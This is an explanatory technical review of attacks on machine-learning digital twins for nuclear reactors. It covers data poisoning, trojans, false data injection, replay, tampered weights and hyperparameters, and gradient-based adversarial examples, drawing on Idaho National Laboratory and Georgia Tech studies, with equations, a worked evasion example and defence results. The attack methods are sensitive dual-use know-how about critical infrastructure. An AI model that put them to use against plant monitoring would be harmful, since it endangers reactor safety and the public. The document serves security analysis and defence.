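# Adversarial and trojan attacks on machine-learning digital twins in nuclear reactors and other critical infrastructure

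## Digital twins, what they infer, and how that can be attacked

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system, kept current with live data from that system. Aerospace firms, carmakers and other manufacturers already use twins widely, and nuclear laboratories are now building them for reactors. Many reactor twins rely on machine learning. In a step called inference, a trained model takes in sensor readings and produces a classification, a forecast or an estimate of something no sensor measures. An attacker who alters the readings, the training data or the model can make the inference wrong without tampering with pumps or valves.

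A machine-learning model can classify reactor data as steady state, when power holds at a chosen level, or transient, when plant conditions are changing. *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (Spirito, Kerby and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University, describes an attacker who hides a behaviour in such a model so that it labels a transient as steady when the data carry a particular pattern. The display then shows normal operation while the plant is changing, and nobody responds. If the model instead labelled steady data as a transient, operators could shut down a healthy plant.

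A wrong label moves nothing by itself. What it can lead to depends on where the twin's output goes.

### Models, shadows and twins

People use the term "digital twin" loosely. Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, classified the manufacturing literature by how closely the computer model is linked to the machine. A digital model has no automatic link, so someone updates it by hand. A digital shadow receives data from the machine automatically but sends nothing back. In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways, so a result computed in the model can change what the machine does. Kritzinger and Karner found little published work on twins in this strict sense and more on models and shadows.

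The return path matters most for security because it lets a full twin turn a false inference into a command. In a shadow, a false inference can affect the plant only if a person acts on it. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) notes that one-way flow is typical of nuclear facilities, which operators isolate from outside networks. A full twin therefore removes some of the protection that this isolation provides.

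The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses a broader definition. Its *Digital Twins* page describes a twin as a software representation of an object, process or system that is "synchronized at a frequency and fidelity sufficient to maintain state concurrence". State concurrence means that the twin matches the plant's actual condition closely enough, and soon enough, for its purpose. The definition doesn't require the twin to send anything back to the plant, but the NRC describes a complete plant system as having four elements: the plant, the twin, the data sent from plant to twin, and the actions and recommendations sent back. These can range from a diagnosis or maintenance suggestion to a control signal. Much of what the nuclear literature calls a twin fits the NRC's definition but would count as a shadow under the stricter scheme.

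### The plant behind the twin

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, fission in the core heats water that pumps circulate under high pressure. This water, the coolant, runs through thousands of tubes inside a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes. The steam drives a turbine, condenses, and returns to the steam generator as feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the steam generator eventually boils dry and stops removing heat from the coolant.

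A scram is a rapid shutdown. In most power reactors, it drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and ends the chain reaction within seconds. The core still produces heat afterward because the radioactive products of earlier fissions continue to decay. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power just after a scram and falls to around half a percent after a day. In a large reactor, that is still more than ten megawatts, so cooling has to continue long after shutdown.

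A reactor has separate control and protection systems. The control system keeps the plant where operators want it by moving rods or adjusting feedwater valves. The protection system compares a few measurements with fixed limits and scrams the reactor when one crosses its limit. So far, reactor twins are used for monitoring and control. A twin with false outputs might cause the plant to be controlled badly or leave operators unaware of its true condition, but a protection system that takes no input from the twin would still scram the reactor at its limits.

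### What a twin infers, and who uses it

At its simplest, a digital twin infers whether the plant is steady or transient, whether it is healthy or faulty, and, if faulty, which fault it has. An operator can check these labels against the raw instrument readings, given time and a reason to look.

Digital twins can also make forecasts. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) describes models that predict flows and levels in a steam generator, so that a control system can check whether the component will stay within its limits. A false forecast becomes apparent when the predicted time arrives, but someone may have acted on it by then.

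Digital twins also infer quantities that no instrument measures. A reactor core has few sensors, so a twin can estimate how neutrons or temperature are distributed between them. Detailed physics simulation is usually too slow for this, so developers use a surrogate model, a fast approximation trained on many runs of the simulation. Errors in these estimates are the hardest to notice because there is no direct reading to compare them with.

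The remaining task is detecting anomalies. A model computes what a measurement should be, and the residual is the difference between that value and the actual measurement. A large residual suggests a failing sensor or component, or interference. The anomaly detector is often also what would catch an attack, so an attacker who misleads it can falsify a reading without triggering an alarm.

Operators may take the output as advice, and maintenance staff may use it to plan inspections and repairs. In maintenance, an error can go unnoticed for a long time. Spirito, Kerby and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a former employee alters the data going to a crack-detection model. The model misses cracks in a reactor's concrete until they are large enough to see, and by then the repair costs nearly three times what early action would have.

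The last use is direct control, where the twin's output drives equipment with little or no human input. Software that chooses and carries out such actions is called an autonomous control system. Idaho National Laboratory tried this in July 2022 on MAGNET, a testbed for small reactors that contains no nuclear fuel. *Attack Surface Analysis of the Digital Twin and Advanced Sensor and Instrumentation* (Spirito, Ly and Veretennikov, 2023) reports that the twin forecast conditions, identified undesirable states in advance and adjusted the controls itself to return the system to a steady state.

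### Reactor twins in 2026

The best-documented early case is the AGN-201 at Idaho State University in Pocatello, a reactor from the 1960s that produces at most 5 watts of heat. In 2023 the university and Idaho National Laboratory connected it to a digital twin, which POWER Magazine's *Idaho Digital Twin Project Trailblazing for Nuclear* called the industry's first near-real-time twin of a nuclear reactor. The twin's purpose was safeguards, meaning checks that a reactor is doing only what its operator has declared.

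Stewart, Ryan and Shields (2024), in *AGN-201 Digital Twin Concept of Operations*, set out how it works. A computer at the reactor sends measurements to a cloud server every five seconds, where three models examine them:

- A recurrent neural network, which takes earlier readings into account, predicts one of six measured quantities from the other five. Staff compare the prediction with the live value.
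- An isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random again and again, picks out points that separate from the rest after only a few splits.
- A surrogate model, which the laboratory built from 196 physics calculations, uses rod positions and temperature to estimate the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before. At steady power this ratio should stay put. A drift of more than two standard deviations, or 0.00036, counts as an anomaly.

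Nothing flows back to the reactor, so in Kritzinger and Karner's terms this is a shadow. The reactor can run without it, and the university must choose to switch the link on for each run. The conditions that shut the reactor down (scram), such as power above 6 watts, do not depend on what the cloud models compute.

In the summer of 2023 the university's operators tested the system by running undeclared experiments, such as putting a polyethylene rod or cadmium foil into the core, which changes how neutrons behave. POWER Magazine reported that the system flagged every change. Stewart and colleagues report more modestly that laboratory staff identified areas of potentially abnormal operation within 15 minutes of the end of the runs, but had to pull the data and run the detection by hand because the software did not yet raise flags automatically. The isolation forest also tended to flag ordinary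 startups and shutdowns. Both accounts describe detecting hidden changes to the reactor from genuine measurements, which is a different problem from detecting false measurements.

Few projects have got this far. Theos and colleagues judge that most work on nuclear twins remains conceptual, fragmented or confined to non-nuclear test environments, and that only a few twins have been validated on operating reactors. They also scored six academic efforts, including the Idaho one, against twelve requirements of their own. None of the six met the requirement for two-way communication or the one for cybersecurity. The scoring is strict, and the team was presenting a competing twin, at Purdue University's research reactor. Still, Purdue seems to have made the most progress toward control. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reported the first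 US experiment in which engineers changed a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time.

Real operating data are also scarce. Most nuclear studies use simulated data with little of the noise and few of the gaps found in real sensor data. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) identifies this as a weakness. The success rates of attacks and defences in a simulator may not carry over to a plant.

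### What an attacker alters

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For a plant, it is simpler to start from what the attacker changes: the live inputs, the training data or the stored model.

**Live inputs.** An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has slightly altered to make a trained model get it wrong. The alteration exploits the model's boundaries between classes and can be too small for a person to notice on a chart. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion. False data injection is cruder and more general. The attacker replaces live measurements with invented ones, and the target can be any monitor, including a person. In a replay attack, the attacker substitutes genuine but old readings. Readings recorded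 during normal operation will pass any test of whether the values look realistic, but a mismatch with something the attacker did not replay can reveal them.

All three require a position between the sensor and the model. Adversarial examples also require knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box results are the worst case, and an analyst should ask how an attacker would obtain that knowledge before treating such attacks as likely.

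Data poisoning means inserting or changing training examples so that the model learns something false. The attacker may want to make the model less accurate in general, or to cause errors in a few chosen cases without affecting overall performance. The attacker doesn't need access to the plant's live network, because the tampering can happen months earlier, wherever someone collects, labels or stores the data. Retraining creates further opportunities for poisoning. The first prediction model for the AGN-201 was trained only on winter data and performed badly in summer, and Stewart and colleagues recommend fairly regular updates to keep the model accurate. An attacker could poison the data used in any of these updates.

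**The stored model.** A trained model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Someone who can alter or replace that file can change the model's behaviour. NIST classifies this as model poisoning and notes that it is a concern where models come from outside suppliers. The term "adversarial reprogramming" usually refers to a different, less common attack, in which crafted inputs make an unchanged model perform a task of the attacker's choosing.

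A trojan, or backdoor, spans more than one of these groups. It is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The attacker can plant it by poisoning the training data, or by retraining a finished model on a mixture of normal and triggered examples and passing it on. Either way, the trigger must later appear in the live data. NIST observes that backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that needs control of both training data and live inputs. That makes it harder to carry out than the others. It is also harder to find, because acceptance tests measure accuracy on ordinary data, which a good trojan leaves almost unchanged.

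| Attack | Access it assumes | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Live data path, plus the model, a copy of it or the ability to query it | Screening for unusual inputs; disagreement with another model |
| False data injection | Live data path and knowledge of normal values | Readings that conflict with physics or with independent sensors |
| Replay attack | Live data path and earlier recordings | A control action with no matching response in the data |
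| Data poisoning | Collection, labelling or storage of training data | A change log for the data set; tests on separately held clean data |
| Trojan | Training data or stored model, and later the live data path | Comparison of weights with an earlier version; screening for the trigger |
| Altered weights | Stored model or its update route | Comparison with a trusted copy |

None of the defences in the right-hand column is guaranteed to work. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Engineers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. NIST also lists attacks that only slow a model down. These matter for a digital twin because late results no longer describe the plant's current state.

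### Two terms that mislead

An attack on inference makes a model's output wrong, whereas an "inference attack", in most security writing, extracts private information without changing the output. Membership inference, for example, determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Model extraction, which NIST treats as a related privacy attack, copies the model.

Spirito, Kerby and colleagues call this copying an "inference attack". In one trial, they gave about 7,000 images to a model that recognises handwritten digits and trained a second model on its answers. The copy agreed with the original on 97.4 percent of some 54,000 other images. In the corresponding test on clothing images, which are harder to classify, agreement fell to 78.3 percent. A good copy can help an attacker prepare an attack on inference, because they can use it to develop adversarial examples in private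 before sending anything to the plant.

The word "trojan" is also ambiguous. In ordinary computing, a trojan is a malicious program hidden inside something that looks harmless. In a neural network, it is a slight change to the weights, not a program, and it can only make the model produce a wrong output when the trigger appears. Malicious software hidden in a model file is a separate threat. Some file formats can carry executable instructions along with the weights, and those instructions may run when someone loads the model. They could steal data or attack other machines while the model's predictions stay correct. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity, but its account of model poisoning mentions malicious code from suppliers, so the two categories overlap.

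Conventional intrusions have occurred at nuclear sites. Spirito and Lamb cite spyware at the Gundremmingen plant in Germany and the Kudankulam plant in India, though neither infection directly compromised the core industrial control systems. Scanning files for malicious code helps against such spyware but will not detect a trojan in a model's weights. A digital signature on a model file helps against both threats, but only by revealing changes made after signing, so it will not expose a trojan that was already in the model when the developer signed it, such as one added during training.

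## The Idaho and Georgia Tech study: attacking a reactor control system built on digital twins

In 2023, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology built an experimental control system for a simulated reactor, using machine-learning digital twins for inference, and then attacked it. They altered its training data, live data and stored models, and asked what the plant might do after a wrong inference, a question that has framed the subject since.

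Spirito and Lamb give the fullest account, which draws on the thesis of Lamb, who also publishes as Patience Yockey. *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems* (Yockey, 2023) describes two testbeds. One is purely virtual and runs Asherah, a pressurised water reactor simulator from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other connects a more detailed simulator to real control hardware, and is the source of Spirito and Lamb's figures.

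### The testbed

The simulator, a commercial product called the Generic Pressurized Water Reactor, models a whole plant. The team was interested in advanced reactors but found no detailed simulator of one with digital controls, so it used a conventional design. The simulator passes its values to a programmable logic controller, the kind of industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves in a real plant. The autonomous control system runs on another machine. It reads 70 variables from the controller every 50 milliseconds and analyzes them in 100-second windows. A separate database holds the training data, and the attacks come from a fifth computer.

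The training data cover seven hours of simulated operation with fresh fuel. In each hour the reactor runs at full power for 30 minutes, at 70 percent for 15, and at full power again for 15. The team also inserted a fault, a feedwater valve closing partway, which made up 1.712 percent of the data. These data are less varied and less noisy than what a real plant would produce over years of operation.

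The control system is designed with four digital twins. A malfunction detector monitors the whole plant. When it finds a faulty component, a classifier identifies whether that component is in steady state or a transient, and a forecaster predicts the component's flows and levels. A strategy selector then uses these outputs to choose a control action. The team left out the strategy selector, reasoning that the right action could be worked out directly from the other three twins. The attacks changed what the twins computed, but no twin was choosing actions, so the effects on the reactor are mostly the researchers' predictions.

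### Three twins, each built twice

The team built two versions of every twin, one with a model type and settings chosen by hand and one tuned by software that tried many combinations and kept the best-scoring one. Automatic tuning appeals to plants with few machine-learning specialists, and the team wanted to know whether it made the control system easier to attack.

The hand-tuned malfunction detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. This one squeezes 70 variables into 8 numbers and expands them back to 70. It can do that well only by learning how the variables normally move together, so it rebuilds unusual combinations badly. The detector measures the damage as a mean squared error:

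MSE = (1/n) × Σ (Rᵢ − Oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of variables, Rᵢ is the rebuilt value of variable i and Oᵢ is the value received. The detector treats an average above 0.0005611 as a malfunction. It flagged 1.744 percent of its training data, close to the true 1.712 percent. For the other version, the tuning software compared seven designs and kept the one whose flagged share, 1.718 percent, was closest to the true figure. A detector can match the total and still flag the wrong points, but Spirito and Lamb report that both versions also distinguished malfunctions from normal operation in live runs.

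The steady-state classifier uses only variables from one steam generator. The hand-tuned version separates steady from transient data with a linear boundary, and the automatically tuned version classifies each point by the most similar examples in the training data. On live data, the hand-tuned version was right 99.28 percent of the time in steady state and 98.56 percent in transients, and the automatically tuned version was right 99.98 and 98.32 percent of the time.

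The forecaster uses the same steam-generator variables to predict their next values, a quarter of a second at a time. Both versions are recurrent neural networks, one tuned by hand and the other automatically. In live transients, the hand-tuned version had a mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between forecast and actual values) of 0.1992, compared with 0.0138 for the automatically tuned one. The automatically tuned one took 20 hours to train on hardware that trained the other in 15 minutes, so it would take longer to rebuild after an attack.

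Spirito and Lamb give no unit for these errors, but they once describe a gap of 0.0484 between two errors as 4.84 percent, which suggests that the team rescaled the data before training. The errors are therefore useful for comparing a model before and after an attack, but they can't be read as kilograms of water per second.

### Who the attacker is

Spirito and Lamb assume the attacker is a third party with an insider's access, such as a contractor, who reaches the control system's internal network while the reactor is down for an outage. The attacker must be on site because the simulated plant has no connection to outside networks. The attacker understands the control system thoroughly, brings their own computers, and connects them to both the system and its training database. They might pass the attack off as routine retraining.

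The study assumes an attacker with a lot of access and knowledge. Such an attacker might also be able to cause trouble without machine learning, by tampering with the controller or with ordinary software. The study is best read as showing what the twins add to the options of an attacker who is already inside. It offers little evidence on how often anyone would get that far. The outage is a sensible time to choose, though, because many outside workers are on site and the control system isn't running the plant.

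Spirito and Lamb count 18 attacks, but there are only three kinds. They count each kind separately for both versions of each of the three twins.

### Poisoning the training data

For the first attack, the team altered one variable in the training database. It set the feedwater flow into one steam generator to the highest value in the data set and held it there throughout. Spirito and Lamb liken this to a large-break loss-of-coolant accident, which is a rupture in the reactor's main coolant piping. The likeness is poor, since feedwater is on the other side of the steam generator from that piping, but the result doesn't depend on it. Nothing happened until the control system restarted and retrained. The forecaster then learned from the false flow, with these effects on its mean absolute error:

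| Data used for the test | Hand-tuned, before | Hand-tuned, after | Automatically tuned, before | Automatically tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.0600 | about 0.141 | 0.0116 | 0.0974 |
| Live, steady state | 0.2023 | below 3.2476 | 0.0166 | 3.2476 |
| Live, transient | 0.1992 | 5.0167 | 0.0138 | 7.1770 |

The figure of 0.141 comes from the difference that Spirito and Lamb report between the two versions after the attack. For the hand-tuned version in steady state, they say only that its error was lower than the automatically tuned version's. *Our models matter* (Yockey, 2023) gives a slightly lower figure, 7.170, for the automatically tuned forecaster in transients, again without a unit.

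In transients, the hand-tuned forecaster's error grew about 25-fold and the automatically tuned one's about 520-fold. The second ratio is so large partly because the automatically tuned model started out so accurate, but its final error was also larger in absolute terms. It overpredicted the steam generator's total flow by 210 kilograms per second, the only result given in physical units. A steam generator in a large plant takes in very roughly 500 kilograms per second at full power, so this is a gross error.

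The malfunction detector and the steady-state classifier barely changed. Spirito and Lamb rightly treat this as the dangerous part of the result. If the detector had raised an alarm, the control system would have treated the steam generator as faulty, and an operator would have had a reason to investigate. Without an alarm, the system treats the plant as healthy and the forecast as accurate, so it corrects for a flow problem that doesn't exist.

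The hand-tuned forecaster predicted too little flow, so Spirito and Lamb expect the control system to add feedwater, perhaps until the steam generator fills with water and has no room left for steam. The automatically tuned forecaster predicted too much flow, so they expect the control system to supply too little feedwater and let the steam generator dry out. Yockey says the system would close the feedwater valve completely. Either error could also end in a scram, and Spirito and Lamb expect the plant's safety systems to compensate for both.

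The other twins missed the attack because the fault was in what the forecaster had learned, and none of them checked another twin's output. The detector checks incoming measurements, but the plant was working normally and its live measurements were genuine. The detector had also trained on the altered data, but it averages its error over 70 variables, which dilutes a problem in any one of them. By the formula above, a single badly rebuilt variable would have to be off by about 0.2 on the model's scale to push the average over the alarm level by itself.

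A simple residual check, which compares each forecast with the reading that follows, would have caught the error. The forecaster predicts only a quarter of a second ahead, so a gap of 210 kilograms per second would stand out almost immediately. Spirito and Lamb recommend monitoring the models' outputs, but they don't describe such a comparison in the system they built. If a control system acted on its forecasts, this check would seem to be a minimum requirement.

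To test a retrained model reliably, engineers would need clean data stored where the attacker couldn't reach it. On the altered training data, the automatically tuned forecaster's error after the attack was only 0.0974, not far above the 0.0600 that its hand-tuned counterpart scored when uncompromised. Engineers who tested it on examples held back from the same database would be using the same false flow data, and might well accept it. Records of changes to the database would also need to be stored out of reach, because the simulated attacker tampered with the database's own logs to hide the changes.

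### Falsifying the live data

The next attack used false data injection, which works without altering or retraining the models. The attacker intercepted data between the controller and the control system and replaced one live value, the reported position of a feedwater valve. The control system received a reading of 30 percent while the real valve stayed half open.

According to Yockey, the attack raised the plant-level twin's mean squared error from 0.00004071 to 0.08385, a roughly 2,000-fold increase. The error grew by more than 20 percent for 50 of the 70 variables, although the attacker had changed only one. An autoencoder can spread an error across variables because it reconstructs all of them from the same few compressed numbers. Yockey doesn't say which version of the detector produced these figures, but the starting error is close to the hand-tuned version's training error. If that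 version was used, the attack raised the error to about 150 times the detector's alarm level.

Spirito and Lamb conclude that the false reading could lead the control system to scram a healthy reactor. The false position matches the fault that the team had spliced into the training data, in which the same valve moved from half open to 30 percent, so the detector responded correctly to the data it received. The attack shows that someone who controls the data can set off an alarm at will, but not that they could hide a real fault from the detector, which would be harder to do and worse for the plant.

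A genuine, independent flow reading would expose the deception, because the flow through the valve should have fallen if it had really closed that far, but it hadn't. Authenticating the messages between the controller and the control system would also help, because the attacker could no longer rewrite them unnoticed.

The two attacks together complicate alarm design. Poisoned training data made the forecaster badly wrong without triggering any alarms, while a single false reading in an otherwise sound system triggered all of them.

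### Tampering with the stored models

In the remaining attack, the team altered the saved models themselves. Spirito and Lamb give no measurements for it. The only available figure comes from Yockey's May 2023 slides, *Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning*. The attacker changed the malfunction detector's weights and settings until the detector classified half of the training data as anomalous, compared with about 1.7 percent normally.

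A detector that raises false alarms half the time is useless, but it is also obviously broken, so a careful attacker would prefer one that misses a particular fault and otherwise works normally. That is much harder to achieve by editing numbers in a file. Yockey's later slides note that the attacker needs to know a great deal about the model's design, can hardly test the change beforehand and may cause unintended effects. They also note that most machine-learning models are stored unencrypted on local disks, so reaching the file may be easier than making the right change to it.

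Spirito and Lamb rate this attack as the least serious, partly because retraining overwrites it. Poisoned data, by contrast, have no effect until a model trains on them. Frequent retraining therefore removes altered weights sooner but also brings in poisoned data sooner. Yockey recommends comparing the saved model files between training sessions, which works well for detecting altered weights. A model shouldn't change when it isn't training, so any difference is suspicious. The comparison can't help with poisoned data, because training is supposed to change the weights.

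Yockey also argues that using several twins limits the damage when an attacker alters one of them. That seems plausible for a detector that suddenly flags half of its inputs, since the classifier and forecaster outputs would still indicate normal operation. The poisoned forecaster is a counterexample. Extra models help only if something compares their outputs and they weren't all trained on the same corrupted data.

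### Is automatic tuning less secure?

*Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* (Yockey, Erickson and Spirito, 2023), the published version of the study, concludes that the hand-tuned and automatically tuned systems were similarly resilient, "proving that neither is inherently more secure". That claim is too strong, because the team built only one example of each twin by each method, for one simulated reactor, and the two forecasters responded differently. Yockey's May slides report that live-data attacks did more harm to the hand-tuned system and training-data attacks did more harm to the automatically tuned one. Spirito and Lamb's September risk ratings reverse that order for the automatically tuned system, ranking live-data attacks above training-data attacks.

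The team wrote its own simple tuner for the automatically tuned forecaster because most of the packages it looked at could forecast only one variable or needed more inputs than the steam generator supplied. The study compared only six models, and it found no clear security reason to prefer one way of building them.

### Trojans and reprogramming

Spirito and Lamb's attack on the training data was data poisoning, although they call it a trojan. Their own definition of a trojan requires a trigger, and the altered data contained none. The attacker held the feedwater flow at a false constant value, and the retrained forecaster was wrong in both steady state and transients.

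The difference matters to a risk analyst because it determines which tests will work. A test on clean data would expose this forecaster at once, but a true trojan would pass it. The study's results therefore can't show how well a trojan would work in a steam-generator forecaster, or how hard it would be to find.

The term "adversarial reprogramming" has a similar problem. Elsayed and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for inputs that give an unchanged model a new task. In their best-known demonstration, they took networks trained to recognise objects in photographs and made them count squares. They surrounded each picture of squares with a computed pattern, and the animal name the network returned stood for a number.

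Spirito and Lamb start from much the same definition and specify that the model's weights don't change. Elsewhere in the same report, however, they apply the term to changes in the model's parameters and to the false valve reading. Their worked example is a model that predicts when a reactor needs maintenance. The attacker adds a little random noise to the model's inputs to try to make it predict wrongly. This isn't reprogramming, because the model still does its original job, only less well. It is hardly an adversarial example either, because random noise pushes the model in no particular direction. A maintenance model that failed under such noise would probably fail on ordinary sensor data too. Spirito and Lamb report no results for this example.

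It is also unclear why anyone would want to reprogram a reactor twin in the original sense. The attacker would be using somebody else's model for their own task, which is more a theft of computing power than a threat to the plant. An earlier scenario from Idaho's programme fits the idea somewhat better. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) lists a reprogramming attack on the video surveillance that controls access to nuclear material, and the technique began with image models. Its chapters on the attacks the team carried out cover model copying, trojans, evasion and flipped training labels, but none is devoted to reprogramming. On this evidence, reprogramming is a low priority for anyone assessing a reactor twin. The maintenance errors and missed anomalies that Spirito and Lamb discuss as reprogramming are real concerns, but they belong under adversarial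 examples and false data injection.

### Attacking the settings, and a proposed response

The same programme produced a companion report on a narrower target. Spirito, Zhang and Hossain (2023), in *Protecting and Defending against Autonomous Control Systems and Digital Twin Cyber Attacks*, consider an attacker who tampers with a model's hyperparameters. These are the settings that people or tuning software choose, as opposed to the weights that the model learns from data. Their example is a neural network that forecasts reactor temperature, and they look at five settings:

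- The learning rate is the size of the step by which training adjusts the weights. If it is too large, training becomes unstable, and if it is too small, the model barely learns.
- The number of epochs is how many times training passes through the data. Too few leave the model crude, and too many can make it memorise its examples.
- The dropout rate is the share of the network that training switches off at random at each step, to discourage memorising.
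- Layer size determines how complicated a pattern the network can represent.
- The activation function is the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input before passing on the result.

Most of these settings matter only during training. Changing a finished model's learning rate, for example, has no effect until someone retrains it. The activation function is an exception, because changing it in a finished network immediately changes the outputs. Tampering with settings is therefore mainly another way to corrupt retraining, and it would pose little risk to a plant that never retrained its twins.

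Spirito, Zhang and Hossain distinguish a crude attacker from a clever one. The crude attacker gives settings unsuitable values at random, and the model's accuracy drops so sharply that monitoring would detect the attack. The clever attacker has the training data, works out which settings matter most and changes them within narrow limits, so that accuracy falls only slightly. The attacker can also change some settings steadily and others in bursts.

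The proposed defence borrows from control engineering. Software keeps a sliding window of recent data, fits a straight line to it and predicts the next point. It acts only when the actual state differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, which avoids constant interference with a healthy system. During training it also watches the validation loss, v, which is the model's error on data held back from training. When v rises above an alarm level, τ, the software converts it into a system state, x, and computes a correction:

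u = −K × x

M ← M − γ∇J(M)

The gain K sets how strongly the defence responds, and the researchers choose it by a standard method for stabilising systems with time delays. M stands for the model's settings, J for the quantity that the correction should reduce, and γ for the size of each step. In effect, the defence treats tampering as a disturbance to correct for, like a gust of wind on an aircraft.

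The alarm depends on a visible loss of accuracy, so an attacker who keeps that loss below τ won't trigger it. Ordinary changes in the plant can also raise the validation loss, so an alarm wouldn't distinguish an attack from a model that had gone out of date. The correction also has a mathematical weakness, because software can adjust a learning rate in small steps but can't move from one activation function to another that way.

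The evidence for the defence is thin. Spirito, Zhang and Hossain show curves in which the learning rate, dropout rate and losses stay steadier with the control than without it, but they give no error figures, detection rates or false-alarm rates. They also include a chart of attack types by training step, but they generated its entries at random as an illustration, so it is not a result.

The two longer scenarios are set at a fictional research company and a bank, not in a reactor. At the company, a hacker slowly alters temperature readings until the security model accepts an intruder's body heat as normal. At the bank, defenders notice that their live model has begun to accept higher temperatures than its twin does. They cut off the intruder, restore an earlier version of the model and retrain it on verified data. Both attacks are again data poisoning, because the hackers falsify sensor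 data that a model learns from rather than tampering with settings. The simulated defence for the bank also smooths the disturbed sensor signal with a moving average until it looks more like the twin's. In a reactor, this smoothing could do harm by making false readings more believable and delaying the signs of a real transient.

One good idea in the bank scenario is to keep a second copy of the model and investigate when the two disagree. This works only as long as the attacker can't reach the copy. Spirito, Zhang and Hossain have the copy synchronise its parameters with the live model at regular intervals, which would transfer any tampering to the copy unless someone checked the live model first.

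Hyperparameters can be protected much more simply. They are a short list of values that should change only when an engineer decides to change them, so a plant can store an approved list offline and compare it with the live settings before every training run. This would catch a clever attacker as easily as a crude one. The companion report includes part of this remedy, as one of its responses to an alarm is to restore the last trusted settings, warn the administrators and pause training. Comparing the settings before training would make more sense than waiting for an alarm.

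## Small signal changes that fool a reactor fault classifier

The false valve reading in the Georgia Tech testbed was a large change to one variable, and the malfunction detector responded to it. An adversarial example instead makes small changes to many variables, each in the direction that pushes the model toward a wrong answer. In 2023, Spirito, Kerby and colleagues tested such attacks on a neural network that identifies what is happening in a simulated pressurised water reactor. The network was right about 87 percent of the time on genuine data, 58 percent under the simplest form of the attack and 32 percent under a stronger one.

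### Following the gradient

Training software computes a loss, L, a number that grows as a neural network's answers get worse. It then computes the gradient, ∇L, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight changed, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker computes the gradient for the inputs instead and adjusts them to raise the loss.

The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

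x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the set of genuine readings, x′ is the altered set and ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any one reading. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate of change, so every signal moves up or down by the full ε.

A gradient is only reliable close to the point where the attacker computed it. A neural network's response is curved, and a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so partway. The repeated version, called projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

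xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

The step size is α, and P keeps each reading within ε of its genuine value. The attack usually starts from a random point within those limits. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can instead lower the loss for that label. Both methods require the model's weights or a good copy of the model.

### A classifier with three signals

Suppose a classifier reads three signals, each scaled so that 0 is the lowest value in the training data and 1 is the highest. It computes a score:

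s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 5x₃ − 3.2

A positive score means transient and a negative one means steady state. During a real transient the signals are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50, which gives a score of 0.5, so the classifier is right. The attacker may move each signal by 0.05. To lower the score, the attacker reduces x₁ and x₃, which have positive weights, and raises x₂, which has a negative one.

| Readings the classifier receives | Score | Label |
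|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.50 | Transient |
| x₁ lowered to 0.55 | 0.30 | Transient |
| x₂ raised to 0.45 | 0.35 | Transient |
| x₃ lowered to 0.45 | 0.25 | Transient |
| All three changes | −0.10 | Steady state |

Changing any one or two signals within the limit does not alter the label. To alter it by changing only one signal, the attacker would have to lower x₃ by more than 0.10, which is twice the limit.

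Random noise of the same size would rarely do this, because only one of the eight combinations of ups and downs changes the label. The difference between deliberate and random changes grows with the number of signals. With 27 equally weighted signals, an attacker's changes have 27 times the effect of one change, while random changes partly cancel and typically have about five times the effect. A classifier can therefore work well under ordinary sensor noise and still fail when someone deliberately changes the signals by no more than that noise.

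### The twelve-class experiment

The Idaho data came from the Generic Pressurized Water Reactor simulator and contained more than 110,000 data points with 27 variables each. The classifier had to choose between normal operation and eleven transients, among them pump trips, a steam-line rupture and a sudden loss of electrical demand. On clean test data it was right 86.98 percent of the time, so it already got about one point in eight wrong. (The team's statement that the one-step attack cost 29.70 percentage points implies a clean accuracy of 87.99 percent, but the difference is too small to matter.)

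The attacker had full access to the model and could move every variable by up to 0.05. Spirito, Kerby and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which means adding altered examples to the training data with their correct labels. They trained one new model on an equal mix of clean data and one-step examples and another on clean data and repeated-attack examples, and attacked each of them afresh. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

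| Attack during the test | Undefended model | Trained on one-step examples | Trained on repeated-attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.98 | 87.98 | 87.63 |
| One-step | 58.29 | 74.02 | 64.58 |
| Repeated | 32.03 | 37.64 | 38.42 |

Adversarial training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the one-step attack, but only about an eighth of that lost to the repeated attack. The defended model was still wrong more than 60 percent of the time, too often to be useful to an operator.

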